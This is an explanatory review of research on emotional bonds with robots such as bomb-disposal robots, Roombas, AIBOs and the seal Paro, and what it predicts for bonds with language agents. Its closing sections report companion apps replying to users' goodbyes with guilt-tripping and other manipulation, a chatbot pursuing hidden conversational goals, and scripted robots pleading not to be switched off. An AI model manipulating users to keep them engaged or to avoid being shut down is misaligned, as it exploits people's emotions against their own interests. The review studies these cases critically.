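# What attachment to physical robots predicts about attachment to language agents

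## What is attachment, and which machines are being compared?

People form emotional ties to machines. They name them, get them repaired and sometimes grieve when they stop working, and for about two decades researchers have studied this behaviour in people who live or work with robots. In April 2018, a Buddhist temple in Japan held a funeral for 114 AIBOs, robot dogs that Sony had stopped making in 2006 (WBGO, 2018). In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to withdraw its language model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users began to build their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The AIBO is a physical robot that cannot hold a conversation, while GPT-4o is a language agent, meaning a conversational system built on a large language model, without a physical body. Far more people now talk to language agents than ever owned a robot pet. Whether the research on robots can predict how people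 attach to language agents depends on whether the same features make people bond with both, and whether people take the loss of each in the same way.

### Attachment and its neighbours

Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech, where a person can be attached to a coat. Their usage follows the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who wanted to explain the tie between an infant and its caregiver. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) describes Bowlby's attachment system as a kind of controller. It works much like a thermostat. The child keeps track of whether a protective figure is within reach, and when a threat or separation pushes that sense of access below a set level, the child cries, searches or moves closer until the level recovers. Tiredness, illness, pain, hunger, strange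 surroundings and a figure who fails to respond also trigger the system.

Four functions follow from this, in adults as well as children. A person stays close to the figure, turns to it for comfort when distressed (*safe haven*), explores more confidently because it is there (*secure base*), and protests, searches or grieves when it becomes unavailable (*separation distress*). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses these four as markers and argues that people's ties to companion apps show all of them. Other researchers dispute this.

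The American-Canadian psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, drew the boundary more finely. In her account attachment is one member of a larger family, the affectional bonds. Khan and Blagrove list five marks of such a bond:

1. It lasts.
2. It is specific to one figure, whom no other can replace.
3. It matters emotionally to the person.
4. The person wants to stay near the figure or in contact with it.
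5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

A bond with these five marks is an attachment only if it also has a sixth, security. *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (Ainsworth, 1989) describes this as getting security and comfort from the relationship while being able to move off from it, with confidence, to do other things. Someone with an insecure attachment still seeks the closeness that would bring comfort but doesn't reliably find it.

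The sixth mark distinguishes attachment from other bonds. On this view, a mother has a bond to her baby but normally no attachment to it, because she does not rely on the child for her own security. A separate caregiving system motivates her. The owner of a robot dog may be in the same position, tending it and missing it but never turning to it when frightened. A funeral for an AIBO is good evidence of grief, but it doesn't show whether the owner relied on the robot for security. *Bond* is therefore the safer word for any felt tie to a machine, whether or not it passes these tests.

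Ainsworth also treated a bond as belonging to the individual rather than the pair. Her definition concerns what one person seeks, prefers and misses, so it allows for attachment to a machine whether or not the machine feels anything back. This answers the common objection that nobody can be attached to a thing that doesn't return the feeling.

People often confuse attachment with anthropomorphism and social presence. *Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It may help a bond develop, but people anthropomorphise readily. Khan and Blagrove note that owners of robot vacuum cleaners give them names and genders and alter their homes to suit them, so anthropomorphism alone does not establish that a bond exists. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* uses *social presence* to mean the sense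 that another entity is there, responsive and socially salient. People can have this sense with a stranger on a train, or with a customer-service chatbot they will never open again, without becoming attached.

One-sided ties to celebrities and fictional characters, which researchers call *parasocial*, come closer. De Freitas counts them among the ways attachment can work without a mutual relationship. But a language agent answers, unlike a pop star. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) points out that researchers built the theory and the questionnaires for passive media, and that neither fits a system that talks back.

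*Emotional dependence* means relying on something to manage one's feelings so much that it becomes hard to cope without it. Bowlby adopted the word "attachment" partly to avoid "dependency", which suggests immaturity. *Problematic use* concerns loss of control over an activity and what that activity displaces. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe the common, milder form as use that displaces sleep, exercise or socialising, and report that half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones. Most of those people would presumably accept another phone with the same apps, so their habit lacks the second of Ainsworth's marks. A secure base should even reduce displacement, because its function is to free a person to go and do other things. Strong feeling for a machine and harmful use of it can occur together, but measuring one is a poor way to estimate the other.

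### The machines

*From robots to chatbots* (2025), a review from Nicolaus Copernicus University, sorts artificial agents by whether people interact with them physically (robots), in a virtual setting (avatars) or through conversation (chatbots). These categories are too coarse for questions about attachment, because they put a bomb-disposal robot and a cuddly robot seal in the same class. The table divides the agents more finely and gives typical examples.

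| Machine | Body | Speech | Acts on its own? | Memory of the user | When available | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled work robot (bomb disposal) | Rugged, mobile | None | Hardly; an operator steers | None | On the job | The operator's unit |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Small, mobile | Beeps or stock phrases | Yes, within one task | A map of the home | At home | The owner, partly through the maker's app |
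| Pet or care robot (AIBO, the seal Paro) | Animal-like, touchable | Mostly animal sounds | Yes, within set behaviours | Slight to moderate | Where it stands, when charged | The owner or care home; the maker for parts |
| Smart speaker (Alexa) | A fixed box | Spoken replies | Mostly on command | Account and preferences | In the room, at any hour | The vendor |
| Scripted chatbot | None | Prepared text | No | Little or none | Online, at any hour | The firm that runs it |
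| Companion app (Replika) | None; often a picture on screen | Open-ended text and voice | May express needs or start a conversation | Persona and shared history | Anywhere, at any hour | The vendor |
| General assistant (ChatGPT) | None | Open-ended text and voice | Increasingly, on tasks | Varies with settings | Anywhere, at any hour | The vendor |

The boundaries between these kinds of machine are not fixed. Engineers have connected the humanoid robot Pepper to ChatGPT, as *From robots to chatbots* notes, and chatbots that began with text have acquired voices. The last two rows also overlap. De Freitas distinguishes companion apps from assistants by their design. Companion apps give empathetic replies where assistants give neutral ones, have no particular task, and exist to sustain a relationship. But users do not always treat the two differently. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, in August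 2025, the Syracuse University researcher Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 posts about it on X, and 22 per cent of them talked about this general assistant as a companion, according to IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*.

The kinds of machine also differ greatly in reach. Sony sold about 150,000 AIBOs, according to WBGO. De Freitas reports that Replika has 2.5 million users and that Character.AI, another companion service, has 28 million active users.

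Control may be the difference that people overlook most easily. After Sony gave up on the AIBO, a repair company called A-Fun kept the dogs going with parts from broken ones, which its staff came to regard as organ donors. The temple funerals began as a way to honour the donors before A-Fun took them apart, as National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* tells it. No repair shop could do the same for GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving as one reason that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. An owner can keep a dead robot dog on a shelf, whereas a user of a hosted language agent keeps at most the transcripts. (Someone who runs a downloadable model on a home computer escapes this.)

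Direct comparison is unreliable because these differences occur together. Moving from an AIBO to Replika removes the body and adds speech, memory and round-the-clock access. If people then behave differently, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Experiments that vary one cue at a time within one kind of machine are valuable for this reason. Khan and Blagrove expect a language model, a virtual character and a robot that nobody can touch to have the same range of calming and regulating effects on a person. They expect a robot that responds to touch to differ from these only in the effects that depend on contact. Their prediction is based on theory and still needs to be tested by experiment.

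### Do people treat computers as people?

The best-known reason to expect robot findings to apply to chatbots dates from the 1990s. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, an idea called "computers are social actors". They reasoned that the brain never evolved a separate way of reacting to social signals from machines, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures, and mostly other humans, behaved socially. They held that people respond this way even when they know they are using a computer, and they distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious and effortful belief.

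*Talking body* recounts that people in these experiments rated a computer more highly when the researchers labelled it a teammate, and that they preferred computers that flattered them. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, they also liked a computer that praised other computers better than one that praised itself. If such reactions are automatic, the type of machine should hardly matter, and a cue that works in a robot should also work in a chatbot because the same mechanism would respond to both.

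Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating the founding 1994 study of whether people are polite to computers. Each participant completed a tutoring session on a desktop computer, took a quiz, and watched the computer score the answers and praise its own teaching. The participant then rated the computer's performance, either on that machine or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to be kinder when an interviewer asks about himself than when a third party asks about him, and in 1994 they treated the computer the same way. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The programmers had avoided obvious human touches, so the computer called itself "this computer" and never "I".

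The original comparison had ten people per group. Heyselaar tested 132 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and found no difference. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same machine or the other one. She suggests one alternative explanation, which is that people used to networked devices may have assumed that the two computers shared their answers, and so were polite to both. The averages are consistent with this, since both of her groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group did in 1994. But ratings by Stanford undergraduates in the early 1990s are hard to compare with those by people recruited at a Dutch university thirty years later, and politeness is only one of the effects that the Stanford group reported.

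Heyselaar's own explanation is novelty. She observes that later studies tended to find social responses where the technology was new to people and to miss them where it was familiar, and she expects robots and chatbots to lose the effect too. Her sorting is rather loose (a robot counts as novel in 2016 and as familiar in 2021), but the prediction can be tested. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* takes the opposite view of language models, because they are still emerging and because they give richer social signals than a desktop computer could. Only the first reason weakens as people get used to the models, since the models will still converse fluently. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* offers a little evidence. It closely repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a personal, humanlike style and found that the style still increased social presence,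 though the effects were generally smaller than before.

*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) revised the theory in a way that matters more for forecasting. It proposes that people apply habits they have learned for dealing with media, not simply the habits they use with other people. If so, someone's politeness toward a vacuum cleaner need not predict their politeness toward Replika. The original theory treated carry-over between machines as the default, but after the revision and the failed replication, it has to be shown case by case. Being polite to a tutoring program in a single session is also very different from forming a bond with it.

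### When a finding carries over

A robot finding *carries over* to language agents when the same cue affects a comparable outcome in the same direction. Suppose people hesitate longer before switching off a robot that has a name. The finding carries over if people also hesitate longer before deleting a chatbot that has a name. It does not carry over if they only rate the named chatbot as more trustworthy, because trust is a different outcome from reluctance to switch something off. The effects need not be the same size, since robot and chatbot studies seldom share a scale.

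Outcomes are hard to compare across studies because the same word can refer to very different things. Khan and Blagrove complain that robot researchers use "attachment" for a trait that people bring with them, an attitude to a gadget and an actual relationship. Mitchell and Jeon reviewed 30 studies of attachment to robots. All of them relied on subjective measures, and by Khan and Blagrove's count, 16 lasted less than a day. Research on companionship is also inconsistent. Banks and Li (2025), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, found more than 50 distinct measured variables across 71 works.

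Sometimes researchers have tried a cue from the robot studies in language agents and got a different result, which counts against the forecast. Often nobody has tried the cue, and the forecast is still open. Khan and Blagrove make this distinction in their own scheme by recording most criteria as met, not met or not tested, so that a study that didn't test for security isn't mistaken for one that tested for it and found none. A few robot findings have no counterpart in language agents. For example, researchers can't test whether stroking a language agent's fur calms people, because it has none.

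## How do people bond with the robots they work and live with?

Laboratories are poorly suited to studying how bonds develop, yet 17 of the 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's *Exploring Emotional Connections* were done there. Only eight took place in people's homes, and the longest of those lasted four months. Most of the evidence on lasting ties to robots comes instead from soldiers who relied on a robot at work, owners who wrote about theirs online, and care homes where researchers introduced one.

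### Bomb-disposal crews

The best-known field study is *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter's (2013) doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, which concerns robots that nobody designed to be likeable. Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel (22 were men, according to the Christian Science Monitor). She found them in 2011 through social media, fliers and, most successfully, each other, and interviewed each for about 40 minutes in a coffee shop or over Skype. The robots had cameras and a gripping arm, and an operator steered them remotely towards a suspected bomb so that nobody had to walk up to it.

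All 23 people Carpenter interviewed defined the robot as a tool or a machine, but many also gave it a name. One man called his Fido because he looked after it as he would a dog, and an operator called Edison named his Ed. (Carpenter changed the robots' nicknames to protect her interviewees, according to University of Washington Magazine.) Connor, a young Army sergeant, said his team had named every robot it used. Towards the end of their tour, the team's three men were sleeping in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the most junior of them called it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle. After Danielle blew up, the team voted on names for its replacements.

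Naming seems to have depended on the crew as well as the robot. Jed, a Navy senior chief, had served on a younger team that named its robots and an older one that never thought to. Carpenter noticed that her interviewees spoke in human terms about robots but not about their other everyday equipment, though she points out that people also name cars, tanks and rifles.

When a bomb destroyed a robot, the operators had mixed feelings. Jed was angry that somebody had blown it up, worried that he was now one step closer to having to leave the truck himself, somewhat melancholy, and relieved that the bomb had hit the robot and not the crew. He called it a tool and, a moment later, a "poor little fella". Ben, an Air Force staff sergeant, felt a sense of loss but said it was nowhere near the loss of a friend. Carpenter calls this wavering the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma", in which the operators knew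 what the robot was but had no settled way of treating it. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said the most common emotion was anger and frustration with the robot itself, which lost radio contact and sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find.

Many operators also described the robot as an extension of themselves, and one called it an extension of his hands. Simon, an experienced Marine, said you could tell who was at the controls from the way a robot worked. Carpenter cites an experiment by Groom and colleagues (2009) which suggests that people more readily see a robot as an extension of themselves when it looks less human. This part of her findings is hard to apply to language agents. An operator identifies with the robot because he controls its every movement, whereas someone talking to a chatbot is dealing with another party.

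#### Would another robot do?

The most repeated story about soldiers and robots came from a manufacturer. *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots*, a Reuters report by Rothstein, quotes Colin Angle, then head of the robot maker iRobot, telling a technology conference about a robot called Scooby Doo. Angle said it had completed 35 missions before a bomb destroyed it, and that a soldier begged the repair technicians to fix it because it had saved his life. In the version on the blog Bayou Renaissance Man (2012), the technician offers the soldier a new robot and he refuses it.

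The refusal would matter a good deal if it happened as told, because the soldier turned down an available alternative. Khan and Blagrove argue that evidence of a bond with a particular partner has to include an alternative the person could have chosen, and that use, liking and hours spent together are not enough. But the anecdote is second-hand and told in part by the head of a company that sells robots, and a case in Carpenter's interviews points the other way. Brady, an Army sergeant, named his robot Elly, called her "honey" while he worked the controls, and washed her down after missions. Yet he said he wouldn't really miss a specific robot, because the unit had spares. He minded having to learn the quirks of a new one after four months with the old, as a driver might with a new car.

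Other soldiers did have favourites. In Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle*, Sergeant Michael Maxson recalls that his company always wanted "Sgt. Talon" as its main robot, because nothing bad happened when it was working. They promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts". The preference was real, though it sounds partly like faith in a lucky charm. The Army treated the machines as interchangeable. The U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* describes a repair shop that aimed to finish within four hours and sent everyone away with a working robot, though not always the one they had brought in.

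#### Did feelings change decisions?

Carpenter's interviewees said that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Brady answered "yes and no", but explained that he would much rather lose a robot than a human being. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013), however, quotes Carpenter as saying that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making". Her dissertation is more cautious, reporting little information on the point and recommending further research. The effect is a reasonable worry for future robots, but her interviews don't confirm it.

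They don't refute it either. An operator who said he had hesitated to risk a robot would be admitting that he had left a colleague in more danger, which few people in that job would want to do. Several interviewees also described putting their emotions aside to work, so they may have underreported what they felt. On the other hand, Carpenter asked some of them directly whether they had named a robot or treated it as more than a tool, and such questions can prompt stories that people would not otherwise have told.

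Stories also change as people repeat them, and in one case a joke at the operator's expense became something that sounds like mourning. In the dissertation, Ben recalls that a friend lost a robot to a bomb, and that the next day a sign appeared with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?" In University of Washington Magazine, a soldier puts a sign on his own wrecked robot that reads "why me?"

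Interviews after the fact are good evidence that people name their robots and grow fond of them, and of how they explain this. They cannot show how common the behaviour is, particularly with 23 participants who mostly recruited one another, or whether a name or a feeling changed what anyone did on a mission. Testing for such a change would require comparing the mission records of crews that had grown fond of their robot with those of crews that had not.

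### Vacuum cleaners and robot dogs

Some owners of the Roomba, iRobot's disc-shaped cleaning robot, behave much as the soldiers did, even though their lives don't depend on the robot. In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) collected 760 messages from an online forum for Roomba owners and found that 188 expressed some closeness to the robot. They then interviewed 30 forum members, 18 by telephone and 12 by email, who had owned a Roomba for ten months on average.

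Twenty-one of the 30 owners had named their robot. Sixteen spoke of it as having a gender, always male, and 18 felt it had intentions, feelings or a character of its own. When the researchers asked who lived in the household, three people included the Roomba, with its name and age. Owners said they worried about their robot and felt sorry for it when it got stuck, and one man was surprised to find himself scolding his Roomba and his mopping robot for nearly colliding in the kitchen.

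In 27 of the 30 households, people had also changed their homes to suit the robot. Most of the changes were small, such as lifting cables off the floor so that the Roomba would not get tangled in them. One woman threw out a shaggy rug that kept jamming its brushes, and another household bought a refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot to clean there. Much of this was practical, but when Sung and colleagues asked whether picking things up was a burden, some owners called it the least they could do, considering how hard they worked the robot. These owners seemed to feel indebted to the robot in a way that people usually don't to a dishwasher.

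The owners differed over whether they would accept another Roomba in place of their own. One household had to exchange its robot, Spot, for a different unit and had "some real reservation" about sending Spot back. Another owner had bought one of the first Roombas, which tended to break down, and kept buying replacements. Two more women said they could never be without one. These three sound devoted to having a Roomba, and any working Roomba would probably satisfy them.

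The figures describe enthusiasts, because Sung and colleagues deliberately chose people whose posts already expressed strong ties to the robot. They acknowledge that other owners may differ. A larger survey by Sung, Grinter and colleagues, *Housewives or Technophiles?*, covered 379 owners but dealt with who they were and how they used the robot. There is some evidence that people other than enthusiasts name their robots too. The robotics researcher Jodi Forlizzi studied households to which she and a colleague had given a Roomba, so these people had not sought one out. In *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, one family calls its vacuum cleaner Robby and a woman says "Excuse me" after bumping into hers. Still, 21 out of 30 is not a reliable estimate of the rate among ordinary owners, most of whom probably treat the robot as an appliance.

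Sony, unlike iRobot, designed its robot for company. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings in online forums about the AIBO, which came from 182 adult owners according to Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*. They sorted what people wrote by how it presented the robot:

| How the owners wrote about AIBO | Share |
|---|---|
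| As a piece of technology | 75% |
| As having mental states, such as feelings or intentions | 60% |
| As a partner in a social relationship | 59% |
| As having lifelike qualities | 49% |
| As having rights or deserving blame | Under 10% |

The last figure comes from the Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* and refers to owners. The categories overlap, so many of those who discussed AIBO as a machine must also have written about its moods or companionship. These owners wavered as the soldiers did, though they were under no pressure.

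Forum posts have an advantage over interviews because nobody prompted the owners to say these things. But posts take little effort to write, and an owner who says her robot is sulking may be joking. Moral standing is a stricter test, because saying that a robot has rights means accepting some limit on what one may do to it. Hardly any owners said this about their robots.

A few nonetheless acted as though they owed it something. Genie Boutchia of Plymouth, Massachusetts, told the Christian Science Monitor that she felt guilty when Lila, the oldest of her three AIBOs, got less playtime than the newer ones. When a buyer offered her $850 for Lila, she decided not to sell. She knew the robot had no feelings. Her choice is better evidence of a bond with one particular machine than affectionate posts are, because she turned down the money even though she had two more advanced robots at home.

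### Paro in care homes

Soldiers and hobbyists are unusual people, and their bonds with robots formed outside controlled experiments. Trials of the robot seal Paro partly avoid both problems. The residents who meet Paro did not seek out a robot. Paro has sensors in its artificial fur, moves its head and tail, and responds to voices.

In *Living With Seal Robots*, Wada and Shibata (2007) describe introducing the robots to a care house for elderly people in Japan in June 2005. They filmed the public areas from 8:30 a.m. to 6 p.m., interviewed residents about their social contacts, and tested their urine for two hormone products that indicate how well the body is coping with stress. After the robots arrived, residents interacted more with each other and their stress readings improved. But the study had no comparison group, so the cameras, the researchers or having something new to talk about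 could have had the same effect.

A fair comparison with Paro gives the control group something soft to hold and a similar amount of attention. Moyle and colleagues did this in a cluster-randomised trial in Australia, which assigned residents with dementia to treatments in groups rather than individually. Some had sessions with Paro, some had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest received their usual care. According to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a review of such trials, the sessions lasted 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Armbands recorded the residents' movements, with usable daytime data from 67 people in the Paro group, 55 with the switched-off seal and 53 under usual care. Residents with the working robot had a greater reduction in steps by day and by night, and in daytime physical activity.

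A resident who paces may walk less because she is calmer or because she is sitting still with a seal on her lap, and armband data can't distinguish between these explanations. Residents also didn't all benefit equally. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology in dementia care, describes an analysis of a ten-week Paro programme in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more. It recommended reserving Paro for people with low to moderate agitation.

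In a Spanish trial, Valentí Soler and colleagues assigned 101 nursing-home patients with dementia, by living unit, to therapy sessions with Paro, sessions with the small humanoid robot NAO, or a control group. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* reports that after three months apathy had fallen further in both robot groups than in the control group, but irritability was worse with Paro, and delusions and mental state were worse with NAO. In a second phase with 110 patients, Paro improved quality of life but again raised irritability, along with hallucinations. NAO's human shape gave it no obvious advantage over the seal-shaped Paro.

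These trials provide better evidence of comfort than of bonds. A resident might stroke Paro for a quarter of an hour as a treatment and then hand it back to a nurse, but nobody recorded whether she would have minded getting a different seal next time. Even the evidence of comfort is weaker than Paro's reputation suggests. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People*, a 2014 Paro study, acknowledges that proof of the robot's effects is still lacking, partly because observers may see the effects they hope to see.

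### After the novelty

People often take great interest in a new gadget and then forget about it. Heyselaar attributed people's politeness to early computers to novelty, which could also explain much of what robot owners report in their first weeks. To learn what happens after that, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roombas to 30 households and made a total of 149 visits over six months for *Robots in the Wild*.

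Forum studies are particularly bad at detecting a decline in attachment, because owners who lose interest stop posting and drop out of the sample. Takada and colleagues (2024) instead used activity logs from 259 owners, which are better evidence because they record what people do with a robot on dull days as well as memorable ones. Theirs was the largest study in Mitchell and Jeon's review, with participants aged 20 to 80, about three quarters of them women. It covered two months, which is long for a study in this field, though still short for a relationship.

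Zhao and McEwen placed a robot with families for 180 days. When they returned to 19 of those families four years later, 18 still had it. If novelty were all that tied people to a robot, more of these families would probably have got rid of theirs. But families can keep a robot without using it. Like outgrown baby shoes, it may matter mainly as a reminder of the years when a child used it.

Some ties to robots seem to strengthen with time. The soldiers Carpenter studied were more likely to name a robot the longer they had worked with it, and Jed said that affection grew as the robot kept doing work that could have killed him. Attachment can grow this way even as people become less curious about what a robot will do next, because their shared history with it gets longer as long as it still has a job to do. People have less reason to stay attached to a robot that exists only to entertain once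 it stops entertaining them.

### What the settings have in common

People bonded with machines that could not talk and did not look human. A lifelike body can even put people off. One man in Sung and colleagues' study wanted an AIBO, but his wife refused to have a "fake dog" in the house and was more comfortable with robots that didn't imitate living things.

In nearly every case, people have routine contact with the robot and look after it. A man who lived alone felt closer to his Roomba than to his mopping robot, which worked in the kitchen and bathroom, where he spent less time. Soldiers washed their robots and charged the batteries, and Roomba owners spent about 15 minutes cleaning the brushes and motors, often after every run. Carpenter told University of Washington Magazine that this maintenance puts the operator in something like a caregiver's role. It is hard to say whether care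 or attachment comes first, because people also take better care of things they already like. They may also have a selfish reason to do so. The man who named his robot Fido kept it in good order because he knew that if it failed, he would have to approach the bomb himself.

Only the soldiers faced danger with their robots, but Roomba owners bonded with theirs too, so a bond can evidently form without shared danger. Danger may still deepen the bond, since the soldiers often expressed gratitude for a saved life, while the Roomba owners interviewed were thankful only for a clean floor.

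A language agent can easily become part of someone's daily routine, but it needs much less looking after than a robot because it has no battery to charge or brushes to clean and never gets stuck under a chair. But it can respond socially, and Carpenter suspected that the operators she studied kept seeing their robots as tools partly because the robots could not. Expecting people to form the same bonds with language agents means assuming that conversation can partly take the place of upkeep.

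## Does a machine that seems to act on its own draw a stronger bond?

Some machines state preferences, claim to be frightened or lonely, or object when someone tries to switch them off. Signs like these, which suggest that a machine has aims, preferences or needs of its own, make up its *apparent agency*. People react to these signs, although a script or a hidden operator can produce them. Even simple shapes on a screen look alive to people if they seem to pursue goals or avoid obstacles, as Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues note in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007).

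If people bond more strongly with a machine that seems to act on its own, they should be more reluctant to harm it or part with it. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving people the chance to switch a robot off.

### Switching off a robot

Bartneck and colleagues used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable, cat-like face. Each participant worked with it for eight minutes on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable (it asked politely whether it could make a suggestion) or disagreeable (it insisted that it was its turn). Participants were warned in the instructions that switching the robot off afterwards would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to plead. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial, like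 HAL's in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All 38 participants with usable data switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when the robot had been clever and agreeable, 17.7 when it was agreeable but poor at the game, 15.3 when it was clever but disagreeable, and 11.8 when it was neither. Each of the two clever conditions had only eight people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. They also consider whether people hesitated over the clever robot simply because it seemed more expensive to wipe. They doubt it, arguing that people about to kill a living thing worry about the ethics before the cost. But this assumes that the participants saw the robot as alive, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

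The differences are also hard to attribute to agency, because the robot pleaded in every condition. The disagreeable robot arguably showed more will of its own, since it insisted on its turn, yet people switched it off sooner. Hesitation doesn't seem to measure fondness either, because participants hesitated longer before switching off the clever robot, even though they enjoyed playing with it less than with the robot that played poorly.

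Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, varied whether a robot pleaded to be left on. In the study, 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with NAO, the small humanoid robot also used in the Spanish dementia trial. NAO chatted, told jokes and mentioned its upcoming birthday with some participants, and kept to the task with the others. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, NAO replied "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would never get light again.

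Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea left it on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. When asked why, eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they thought they were free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Because Horstmann and colleagues assigned the plea at random, this is good evidence that a show of agency changes what some people do to a robot. Still, 70 per cent of those who heard the plea switched the robot off.

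Hesitating to switch off a robot that pleads to stay on is weak evidence of a bond. A chatty session should help a bond to form, but in an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues it made no significant difference to whether people left the robot on. Among those who switched it off, people hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded. They took 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 when the pleading robot had been chatty and 4 to 5 when the robot did not plead. Horstmann and colleagues think the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the businesslike robot, so much of the delay may have been puzzlement. People did like the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress after switching it off, but they did not take longer to do it. The stress is therefore closer than the hesitation to what a bond would produce.

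### Robovie in the closet

Children often side with a robot that protests. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie greeted them by name, showed them an aquarium and asked for a hug, which nearly all of them gave. A second experimenter then interrupted a game of I Spy to put the robot in a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. A hidden operator controlled everything the robot did, but 81 per cent of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a nearby computer was controlling it.

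In interviews afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. 98 per cent said the same about a person, and none did about a broom. Among the 15-year-olds, 37 per cent objected to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with 70 per cent of the 12-year-olds. Only 14 per cent of all the children thought that a person could not own Robovie.

Robovie's protest probably influenced the children's answers. The robot had complained of unfairness, and 35 per cent of the children's justifications concerned fairness when they discussed the robot, compared with 10 per cent when they discussed a person. They may have picked up the argument from Robovie. Because every child saw the protest, Kahn and colleagues could not measure how many would have objected without it. Hardly any of the children spoke to Robovie during the protest, although a child in a laboratory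 has good reason not to interfere with an adult.

### Bonds without agency

In *What makes people empathize with an emotional robot?* (2013), participants empathised more with a robot that passed on a distant user's emotions than with one that expressed emotions of its own. This makes sense if they were responding to the distant user. If so, sympathy for a pleading robot may be a weaker version of the sympathy people feel for each other.

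The bomb-disposal robots are a clearer counterexample to the idea that people bond only with machines that seem to act on their own. The operators Carpenter studied steered the robots themselves, yet some still grew fond of them.

Agency might still strengthen a bond that forms for other reasons, such as gratitude or months of shared work. To test this, researchers would need to give similar robots to many people, have only some of the robots express preferences, and compare people's attachment months later. The experiments with the iCat, NAO and Robovie lasted minutes, so they measured people's reactions to robots they had just met.

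### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Robot designers rarely plan for when someone turns a robot off, according to *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of a robot's shutdown. But Character.AI, which runs language agents, has considered what to tell users who leave. In 2025, it warned users about to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", as Shen, Huang and colleagues report in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026).

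A language agent can also seem to have a will of its own in conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with Day, a chatbot with hidden conversational goals. When Day kept pressing them about their feelings, they saw more intention in it, and some felt "pushed". When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over. One woman said it had "a mind of its own". When the researchers later revealed Day's strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. Apparent agency made Day seem more like a person, but it didn't always make participants want to talk to it.

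The closest match to the switching-off experiments is a user saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. In long conversations the share was more than half.

They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation and sent a goodbye after four exchanges, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or described physically holding the user back. PolyBuzz did this in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.AI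 in 26.5, Chai in 13.5 and Flourish in none.

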